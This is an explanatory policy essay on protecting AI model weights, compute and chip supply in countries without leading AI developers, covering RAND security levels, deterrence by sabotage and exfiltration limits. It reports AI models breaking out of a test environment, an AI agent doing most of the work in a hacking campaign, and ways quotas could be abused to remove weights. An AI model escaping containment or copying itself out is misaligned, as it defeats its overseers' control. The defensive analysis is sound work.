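# AI security measures for countries without leading AI developers

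## What countries without leading AI developers have to protect

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Other countries rent access to those models, download the ones that developers give away, or build weaker ones of their own. A *non-leading state* is a country whose own developers do not produce the most capable current models. Some non-leading states, including Japan and France, are *middle powers*, which have enough money, industry or diplomatic weight to shape their own AI policy. What a government needs to protect depends on what it has inside its borders. One country may have a data centre running an American company's model, another a chip factory, and another only hospitals and tax offices that depend on foreign software.

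### Weights, training and inference

A general-purpose AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes such a model as a network of simple processing units in which every connection has a strength. These strengths, called *weights*, determine what the model does. During *training*, software feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The developer then refines the model on smaller and more selective data, a step called *fine-tuning*.

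*Inference* is the use of the finished model. When someone types a request, chips that hold the weights in memory calculate an answer. Training and inference both need *compute*, which means the chips and the data centres that house them.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines a *frontier model* as one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. If the developer keeps the weights secret and sells access over the internet, the model is *closed*, and the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. Anyone can download the published weights of an *open model*, run them on their own machines and alter them. The developer cannot recall an open model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

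### Why copying costs so little

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI, cost $490 million, though this figure depends on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from its previous model. Training cost estimates like this leave out most of the expense of development, because developers run many experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final training runs for the models it released.

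All of that spending produces one file, the model's weights. The weights of Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). They fit on an ordinary hard drive and would take about three and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. Someone stealing a closed model of similar size from its servers would need about the same storage and transfer time.

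A thief also has to run the copy. According to RAND (2024), this requires only chips for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network before training. A thief might work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the price of inference at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. Inference also needs much less hardware than training. Twelve Nvidia H200 chips, with 140 gigabytes of memory each, could just hold Kimi K3's weights, though a working installation would need somewhat more. A rival who wanted to reproduce the model without stealing it would need the training data, the research and thousands of chips.

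RAND points out that terabytes of weights are easier to watch for on a network than a few pages of design notes, which helps the defender. Still, RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irretrievably. The press reports it cites concern a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. Mistral's case shows that weights developed outside the United States and China are also at risk.

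### Where the compute and the developers are

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, states that 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which found in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 per cent. That estimate is well over a year old, and the Gulf states and others have been building computing capacity since.

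Ownership of the world's AI compute is also concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A chip can stand in one country and belong to a company from another, which matters for any state that invites those companies to build on its land.

AI developers are as concentrated as the machines. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from the United Kingdom, France and Canada. The count relies on a list that Epoch AI selects by hand, so it shows a pattern but is not a complete tally. It also overstates the position of the smaller producers, since a notable model need not be a frontier model. When the commentator Dror Poleg weighted the models in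 Epoch's database by training compute, using data up to August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the total.

These two countries are far from equal in hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Both countries also depend on Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

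Many countries have no suitable chips at all. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud facilities in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. They called countries with chips fit for training the "Compute North", those with chips fit only for inference the "Compute South", and those with no GPUs the "Compute Desert".

CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) tracks 184 state-backed projects in 67 countries that aim to increase self-reliance in AI, though 40 per cent of those countries back only one project.

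Most of these projects still depend on foreign technology. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and CNAS found that four-fifths of those involve an American company.

### What each country holds

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example of a state that hosts foreign technology. The American company Oracle runs a cloud for the Abu Dhabi government on more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with a budget of $3.54 billion. A much larger data centre, part of the Stargate initiative, was under construction there in November 2025. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt campus, for which the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. An operator that runs a closed model in a local data centre needs to keep a copy of the weights there. The host country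 then guards an asset that belongs to a foreign company and whose theft would harm people far beyond the country's borders.

South Korea builds its own models. A consortium under SK Telecom trained A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters (roughly, weights), in about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 chips. That is large for a national project. CNAS reports that about two-thirds of the state-backed models that countries train from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and that all of them lag far behind the frontier. The consortium published A.X K1's weights, so nobody needs to steal them. South Korea still has to protect the data, the training machines, any unreleased successor, and the integrity of the copies in use. A Swiss example shows why the copies in use matter. The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential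 documents, and an intruder would probably care more about the documents than about the model.

Taiwan makes chips for the AI supply chain. TSMC's factories, designs and process knowledge are worth more to an attacker than any model trained in Taiwan, and damage to them would affect AI developers everywhere. Taiwan's role in the supply chain also gives it bargaining power, and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, considers this kind of leverage valuable in almost every technological future.

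Many countries have only users and public systems to protect. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack predates today's AI models, but it gives an idea of what a small state could lose if AI makes such attacks cheaper.

Some countries have more than one of these assets to protect. Taiwan also backs a model for its financial sector, and India, South Korea and the United Kingdom each run programmes in compute, models and data.

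The United Kingdom is a borderline case for another reason. Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American, and Stanford HAI counts its research under Google when ranking organisations. Britain therefore has frontier researchers on its soil, whose knowledge is itself a target, but does not control the company that employs them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that research insights, unlike weights, are not contained in a single file, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. Britain has no more say than other non-leading states over who gets access to the finished models.

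### Attackers and harms

RAND sorts attackers on AI systems into five classes, from opportunistic criminals to state operations with very large resources, and matches them to five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Criminals mostly want money and may prefer a ministry with unpatched software to a well-guarded laboratory. Insiders, such as employees and contractors, already have legitimate access, which makes them most dangerous where the asset is know-how.

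State attackers have the most staff and patience. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusion attempts succeeded.

An intrusion can also happen without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an environment the company believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. Any country that runs capable models can make the same mistakes.

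The harm may be theft, sabotage or loss of service. After a theft, the owner still has the original model and may not notice for some time. The thief can run the copy privately, much as if it were an open model, and the owner can neither monitor nor recall it. Sabotage includes tampering with a model, its data or the code around it, as well as physical damage, as in the strikes on Gulf data centres. Loss of service can result from theft or sabotage, or from a foreign government's order, such as the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

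| What the country holds | Theft | Sabotage | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign weights in local data centres | A copy of a closed frontier model | Damage to power, cooling or chips; altered weights | The foreign owner withdraws its model |
| Weaker models of its own | Unreleased weights, confidential data | Poisoned training data | Foreign chips or cloud services stop |
| Chip-supply firms | Designs and process knowledge | A halted factory | Customers abroad go without chips |
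| Users and public systems | Personal and state records | Corrupted records | Public offices, or the foreign models they use, stop working |

### Four priorities

Advisers disagree about what governments should do first. Some favour security measures that a country can take alone, such as guarding the weights and data centres on its soil and learning to test models built elsewhere. Others would first secure access to foreign frontier models, either by negotiating guarantees or by aligning with one of the two AI powers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes alignment as an option. Advocates of open models, including Gomes, want countries to build on weights they can download and run themselves. Supporters of an international agreement want states to accept common limits or safeguards, along with a way to check that others comply.

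## The case for security measures a country can take alone

Supporters of security measures that a country can take alone say a government can adopt them without first deciding who is right about the future of AI. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, calls a policy *robust* if it helps in every future CFG considers, and its *AI Preparedness* counts high-security data centres as robust. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly recommend *low-regret* policies, which cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger that prompted them never arrives.

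### Four premises

The argument for acting alone runs as follows.

1. A country needs no other government's consent. It can vet staff, guard buildings, monitor networks and hire people to test models, whatever Washington and Beijing decide.
2. The measures pay off whether AI progress is slow or fast. If progress is slow, a secure data centre still protects state secrets. If it is fast, the same data centre protects models whose theft could be disastrous. A government that waits to find out may start too late, because such facilities take years to build.
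3. The measures keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. Rival states want this too, since terrorists with a stolen model could attack any of them.
4. The measures prepare the ground for later agreements. A treaty on AI would need inspectors, working methods of verification and secure places to examine models. A country can start on all of these before a treaty exists.

If the premises hold, these measures benefit almost everyone, including governments whose first priority is access to foreign models, open models or a treaty. But the premises do not show that the measures are sufficient or the best use of a limited budget.

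A country can post guards at a data centre without asking anyone, but it often needs foreign permission to obtain the chips and models they protect. Most national AI projects depend on foreign chips, and a country can host a closed model in a local data centre only if the model's owner agrees and the owner's government allows it.

### The Centre for Future Generations' test

CFG's evaluators judged how policies for Europe would perform in each of five scenarios that CFG had published in July 2025. They judged high-security data centres to be helpful in all five, for different reasons.

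| Scenario | What happens | CFG's verdict on high-security data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows and open models spread | Useful for classified work |
| Big AI | Progress continues and a few companies dominate | Important as an alternative to foreign cloud providers |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete and export controls tighten | Essential for protecting weights and sensitive training |
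| Diplomacy | An incident, or strong evidence of danger, leads governments to negotiate | Valuable as neutral ground for verification |
| Takeoff | AI systems fully automate their own research and development | Essential for protecting weights and sensitive training |

CFG began the test with more than forty policies, most from the scenario project and an earlier study of Europe's position in AI, and the rest from academic papers and similar reports. Seven CFG staff members independently scored each policy's urgency, political tractability and difficulty from 1 to 3, and noted the scenarios in which it would be especially valuable or might backfire. Each evaluator also stated an overall level of confidence and picked ten favourites. CFG kept twenty policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many votes. It flagged a policy as potentially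 controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious risks in particular scenarios.

Only some of the twenty concern security. Six would strengthen Europe's economy and its ability to act:

- a unified capital market
- near-industry pay for AI experts in government
- zones with faster permits for data centres
- agile research agencies
- a single rulebook that companies could choose instead of 27 national ones
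- tax systems that could withstand job losses from AI

Seven would make Europe harder to attack or coerce:

- AI-powered cyber defence
- research to harden models against misuse
- high-security data centres
- leverage from Europe's chipmaking technology
- tools for public deliberation and for detecting fakes
- less dependence on others for energy, materials and security
- a firmer place for European industry in the AI supply chain

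The last seven concern influence abroad:

- AI safety research
- simpler digital regulation
- partnerships with countries such as Canada and Japan
- wider use of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI
- a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory
- verification technology
- scientific projects with other countries

CFG suggests that large states such as France and Germany build medium-sized data centres at SL3 or SL4, while smaller states buy access to one or share one. It rates these data centres as urgent, though not very urgent, and as hard to build but politically feasible.

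The most persuasive part of the result is the range of reasons for the data centres, because the case still holds if one forecast turns out wrong. But the proposed uses do not all suit the same building. CFG wants these facilities to run intelligence and defence systems, and also suggests that outside auditors could examine American and Chinese models in them. A government would probably hesitate to let foreign inspectors into a building that holds its defence secrets, so it might need two sites, or at least two separate parts of one.

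### How much the test can show

All seven evaluators work for CFG, which published the results. Independent scoring stops them from swaying one another, but it cannot correct for assumptions they all share. CFG acknowledges that the scores reflect expert judgement and are indicative rather than precise.

A larger problem is that CFG used the same scenarios to find policies and to test them. A policy devised in response to the Arms Race scenario, for example, would later be tested against that scenario. CFG also left out measures that suit only one future, so the remaining policies were partly selected for doing well across scenarios. An outside group with its own scenarios would test the policies harder, especially if one scenario gave a rival state reason to fear Europe's secure data centres. CFG doesn't mention such a reaction in any of its verdicts on the data centres.

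The scenario ratings also leave out cost. In the Plateau scenario, a country could spend a great deal on a building that is rated "useful" even though a few locked rooms would have been enough. CFG scores difficulty separately but never subtracts it from the benefits in each scenario.

CFG also warns governments not to pick policies from the list one at a time, saying that missing parts undermine the whole. Yet its evaluators judged the policies individually, and CFG acknowledges in its methodology that the framework does not capture how they depend on one another. This matters for a country acting alone, which may be able to adopt only two or three of them.

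The rankings also contain a smaller inconsistency. The summary and the conclusion each name six very urgent policies, but only four appear in both. The other two are pay for AI experts and research against misuse in the summary, but simpler regulation and chipmaking leverage in the conclusion. High-security data centres appear in neither list.

The exercise gives a finance minister reasons to consider a secure data centre under five different forecasts, but much weaker grounds for ranking it above other spending.

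### The "low-regret" list for the United States

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, arrived at its list by considering whether to slow the automation of AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this automation. IFP was not certain that slowing it would do more good than harm, so it looked for steps worth taking in the meantime.

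IFP set five criteria for security measures. A measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and cost little or bring clear benefits even if the automation of AI research and its risks prove unlikely. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that someone could easily misuse. IFP found 23 recommendations that, in its judgement, meet all five criteria.

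CFG asks whether a policy helps in many possible futures, while IFP asks what happens if the feared future never comes. IFP's question is more useful for a small country with a tight budget because it accounts for what the country would lose by preparing for a threat that never arrives.

Much of the list would work outside the United States. The easiest part to copy is what IFP calls resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from disruptions that AI causes. Resilience measures include finding and patching flaws in widely used software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for new pathogens. They protect a country even from models it has no control over. IFP estimates that Chinese and open models trail the frontier by about eight months, and it expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills,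 by the end of 2026. On these estimates, restricting closed American models and guarding their weights only delays the danger by months, and a country has to use that time to repair its defences.

Work on verification also carries over, and a middle power could make a visible difference to it. IFP says that, even on optimistic counts, barely fifty people in the world work on technical methods for checking how others use their AI chips. One of its proposals is a contest between teams, which could include national testing institutes such as Britain's. Each team would receive a small computing cluster and sign mock agreements with the others. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without being caught, or that proved another team had broken one.

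Countries that host data centres have a further reason to take part. IFP notes that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of compute in third countries. It reports a White House claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, accessed through a cloud service. If so, inspectors who visited only the United States and China would have missed the training of a leading Chinese model. IFP wants countries with testing institutes, including China, to develop common verification techniques.

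A third element is a secure cluster. IFP asks the US government to agree on guidelines for protecting weights at SL4 or SL5 and to build a prototype cluster. The cluster could hold especially sensitive models, and evaluators could test new models there with less risk that one escapes, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026. A middle power could build a small version if it could buy the chips.

The recommendations on export controls do not transfer, because they depend on American authority over chips and chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make some of that equipment, could instead face American pressure to tighten their own controls. IFP supports a bill that would have Washington negotiate tighter controls with allied governments or impose them itself.

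IFP classifies protecting model weights as a way to extend the American lead over China. The security measures that stop terrorists from stealing weights also stop Chinese intelligence, so the Chinese government will not see them as benefiting everyone.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that can neither steal nor stop a powerful AI project may become more dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a theory of deterrence that depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the theory against its critics.

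The theory concerns *superintelligence*, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. If only one state had it, that state might quickly develop weapons that could overwhelm every rival, perhaps even those with nuclear arms. Other states could not rely on its promises, and they would also suffer if that state lost control of the system. They would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

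According to Hendrycks and Khoja, states can already carry out such a threat. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Each state knows that its own project is exposed, so it has a reason to avoid the riskiest work, above all handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to disrupt a project in advance rather than to retaliate after an attack.

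*Hardening* a site (making it more difficult to break into or damage) can undermine this arrangement. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They argue that if a state hardens its project and also refuses inspection and talks, others can treat that as proof of hostile intent. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, even protection against theft could make war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a state that cannot sabotage an opponent close to dominance may see few other ways to survive.

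Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, applies a similar idea to allies. Allied countries might supply the United States with chips in return for access to frontier models. Once the United States had superintelligence, it might no longer need its allies and could cut them off. Forethought therefore suggests that allies demand kill switches that could destroy American data centres if access stopped. It credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and expects it to become realistic only after governments understand the stakes.

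The same essay advises middle powers to build secure data centres at home, in partnership with frontier companies, in return for guaranteed access. That combination makes sense for a middle power, but the kill switches would deny the United States the same security that the essay recommends for middle powers.

### Replies to the deterrence objection

Most of the infrastructure that a non-leading state would harden has no part in a race to superintelligence. A medium-sized data centre in Germany that processes classified documents poses no threat of domination, and protecting it does not make it harder for rivals to reach the projects they fear. Hendrycks and Khoja object to hardening that looks like a drastic escalation, which leaves room for ordinary protection. However, a rival could reasonably suspect that a five-gigawatt campus like the one planned in the United Arab Emirates was being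 used to train a frontier model.

Defenders of hardening can also point out that theft and sabotage are separate acts. An operator can make weights very hard to copy and still leave the building, power lines and cooling equipment exposed to attack. This argument holds for missile strikes but much less well for hacking. An intruder who can copy a file can often alter or delete it too, so the same defences stop both. A rival would then be left with only violent options. MAIM relies on small, covert steps to serve as warnings before an open attack, so strong computer security could remove those warnings.

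Better security would also make spying harder, and a government that cannot see inside a rival's data centre may assume the worst. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an article in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that the paper underestimates how hard it already is for rivals to observe each other's projects.

Other critics doubt that sabotage deters anyone. If they are right, hardening would weaken deterrence less. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, checks the theory against seven conditions for successful deterrence. It finds that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it, because developers who discovered tampering could restart training from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected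 only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. MIRI also argues that outsiders could not easily tell when a project had crossed a red line, because AI takes over research gradually. *Against racing to AGI* argues that any such deterrence would probably be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a dangerous project requires.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without permanently stopping a project, because it slows the project, shows how seriously other states take it and forces the developer to spend money on protection. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to react.

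MIRI has the stronger argument about delay, though its evidence is thin. The evidence comes partly from tabletop exercises in which players acted out a conflict between the United States and China, and sabotage never halted AI development. MIRI admits that this is a small sample. Its criticism is also not a case for hardening. MIRI would prefer earlier red lines, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute, and states would still need to be able to see large data centres and stop them. The analysis covers only the United States and China, so it leaves open what a third country should do.

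The United States may reject the idea of stability through exposure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States deter theft and sabotage of its AI systems by committing in advance to responses such as economic sanctions. Under that policy, an ally that disabled an American data centre would count as an attacker unless the United States had agreed to the switch beforehand.

Even an agreed kill switch would cover only the data centres fitted with it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers kill switches on the power supply of military data centres as a way for the United States to reassure its rivals. It notes that the United States could train new AI systems without such constraints, and discusses a rule under which the discovery of unconstrained systems would trigger the switches. Allies relying on Forethought's proposal would face the same problem with any data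 centre they did not know about. The switch would also need strong protection against everyone except its intended holder, because a criminal who gained control of it could shut down the site.

These objections are weakest against the premise about criminals and terrorists. Neither MAIM nor the kill-switch proposal depends on ransomware gangs being able to copy a frontier model, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself argues that all nations have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and it leaves capable states many ways in. But SL4 and SL5 are meant to keep states out, so the deterrence objection is strong against them, especially at sites large enough to train a frontier model. The benefit may also be brief if an open model with the same abilities appears within a year.

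The objection makes the premise about later agreements more important, because inspections could give rivals the knowledge that better security keeps from their spies. The other two premises hold for modest measures but weaken as the site grows. A country can build a very large, heavily protected AI campus without its rivals' permission, but it has to consider how they will react. It could lower the risk by disclosing what the campus is for and letting outsiders check.

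## How model weights are protected

A closed model's weights are harder to guard than most secret files because the model earns money only while chips are using them to answer customers. Nobody could use the model if its weights were locked in a vault on a disconnected machine. Most defences are therefore meant to let requests in and answers out without letting the weights out.

RAND (2024) wrote its guide to these defences after interviewing 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six from national security agencies. The guide covers the theft, copying and imitation of weights, but not sabotage or loss of service.

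### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and each security level describes the defences needed against the class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main requirements | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, software updates within two weeks | None specified |
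| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, strong encryption, an outside security review, staff on call at all hours | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, tightly restricted access to the weights, background checks, expert attack exercises | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use | Four |
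| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or purpose-built hardware, supervised access for everyone | Eight |

Every level includes the requirements of the levels below it. A layer counts as independent if it should hold even after an attacker has defeated all the others. Defenders need more layers against states, which may know of many unpublished software flaws.

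SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort the attacking state makes. SL4 should stop the kind of operation that a leading state can run more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is for the handful of operations that such a state gives top priority, though RAND claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 because some of the equipment did not exist.

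RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories:

- software flaws that let intruders run their own code
- stolen or guessed login details
- weaknesses in the system that decides who gets access
- gaps that bypass the main defences, such as a forgotten copy
- methods specific to AI, such as training an imitation on a model's answers
- eavesdropping, including on signals that equipment gives off
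- physical entry, from a planted device to a military takeover
- compromised suppliers
- people, through bribery, extortion or planted job applicants

The experts scored how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, assuming an average technology company with SL1 defences as the target. Eight methods were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them. RAND also warns that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent software security won't stop a bribed employee.

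The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The lower levels therefore reflect common professional practice, and the upper ones are closer to informed proposals.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

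A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the least protected one. At SL2, a company can keep several copies on its network if each is on a server with the same safeguards. At SL3, it keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and employees cannot make their own. Several people, including a senior executive, must then approve copying the weights to a new data centre.

Misplaced data is common even at large companies. RAND cites a 2023 press report that AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, about 24 times the size of Kimi K3's weights.

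RAND also suggests limits on how many people can work with the weights at SL3. Twenty people could make copies, 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 could run their own programs on them through an interface that restricts output. Everyone else would send the model text and receive text back. Even a narrow interface needs careful design, because someone could repeatedly run a program that reads out a single weight until they had the whole file. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, so an attacker who takes over one account can't weaken the defences alone.

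Some experts told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called such a reduction unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Restricting access could also hinder safety research. Much of the popular software for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, gives users full access to the weights and so breaks RAND's rules for Security Level 3 (SL3). A developer could move this work to an isolated network, but RAND says this is expensive and difficult to scale.

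### Encryption and approved software

Encryption scrambles the weights so that nobody can read them without a key, even someone who steals the disk they are stored on. RAND recommends 128-bit encryption at SL1. From SL2, it recommends 256-bit encryption and keeping the keys in a dedicated management system.

Ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights before they can calculate with them, which leaves the weights exposed while the model is running. *Confidential computing* reduces this exposure. The chip sets aside a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that other software on the machine cannot read. A typical system releases the key in four steps:

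1. The chip makes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the hardware.
3. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If both are correct, the server sends the decryption key to the protected area. If someone has altered the software, no key arrives and the weights stay scrambled.

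RAND sets stricter conditions for SL4. The protected area must generate the key itself and never release it, and the approved software must be unable to output anything except the model's answer. The hardware must also resist physical attack, which confidential computing on GPUs did not do in mid-2024.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step. *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance among the areas considered and ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Neither made the top six for cost-effectiveness. RAND proposes such a module for SL5, modelled on the devices that guard the secret keys of organisations that certify websites. Operators could use the weights inside the module but could never take them out. RAND knew of no working version in 2024, and *AI Security Priorities* still describes the module as something to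 design and build. The two studies share authors, including Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, so their findings are not fully independent.

Encryption may become less reliable. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US cybersecurity officials warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they did not publicly specify the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell whether the methods that protect weights are affected. *No one is safe* (ProtoThema, 2026), an article from a Greek news site, describes a concern that foreign intelligence services are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. This is probably less of a danger for weights than for diplomatic secrets, because a model that a thief could read only after several years would by then be well behind the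 frontier.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

An intruder who reaches readable weights still has to get them out. Kimi K3's weights are public, but the model's 2.8 trillion parameters make it a realistic example of what a thief would have to move. If each parameter takes up 4 bits, the calculation is:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 terabytes

The published file is slightly larger. RAND advises defenders to assume 4 bits per weight even if they store the weights more precisely, because a thief could copy a rounded version that still works well.

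| Limit on outgoing data | Time to move 1.4 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | About 23 minutes |
| 10 megabytes a second | About 39 hours |
| 5 per cent of the file a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years |

The slower rates give defenders more time to notice a theft. At 1 gigabyte a second, staff have 23 minutes to spot the transfer, decide that it is not legitimate and cut the connection. At 10 megabytes a second, they have about 38 hours. The extra time is useful only if somebody is watching, which is why RAND combines the limits with automatic alarms and staff who can respond at any hour.

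RAND's example limit for SL4 would let only 70 gigabytes a year leave the protected site, or about 2.2 kilobytes a second, including answers to customers. AI models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If a token takes about four bytes, the whole site could send around 550 tokens a second. Five or six customers each receiving 100 tokens a second would use up the allowance. An operator could divide the site into many small units, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit, but would then have more copies to guard.

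This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

RAND's examples for SL3 also conflict with each other. RAND suggests that researchers who run their own programs on the weights should together take out less than 1 per cent of the file's size a year, which is 14 gigabytes for a 1,400-gigabyte file. But it also suggests giving up to 50 accounts a quota of 1 gigabyte a month each, which adds up to 600 gigabytes a year. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could remove the whole file in 28 months without exceeding any quota. RAND advises defenders to assume that a tenth of the file, or even less, might be useful to an attacker, who could take a tenth in under three months.

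A limit on network speed can't stop someone from carrying out a hard drive or stealing another copy over a faster connection. It also can't stop an intruder from running the model where it is, or a customer from training an imitation on its answers. But it would slow down a model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer, which looks more likely since OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

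### Insiders and attack exercises

Insiders can get around many of these measures or help someone outside to do so. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL3, the company checks every employee's background and, every six months, screens people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

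For SL4, RAND recommends vetting investors as well as staff. People with direct access to the weights would go through a programme like the US one for people who work with nuclear weapons. Even strict vetting can fail. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade. Some intelligence services train agents long before choosing a target, then help them become strong candidates for sensitive jobs. A private company has little chance of detecting such agents on its own, so the host country's counterintelligence service could help substantially.

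The company then needs to test its defences. In a *red-team* exercise, specialists attack the system with the owner's permission. SL2 requires a review and a test attack by an accredited outside organisation. At SL3, an elite external team receives the source code, employee login details and a substantial budget. It tests each layer separately, and the company treats the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole system. SL4 adds a team with experience of foreign intelligence services, and software that constantly tries to send itself out of the protected area.

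The experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked common specifications for top-level exercises second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such exercises, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendation. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. RAND had already included outside testing in SL2, where its experts largely agreed, so the basic case for such testing does not depend on that ranking.

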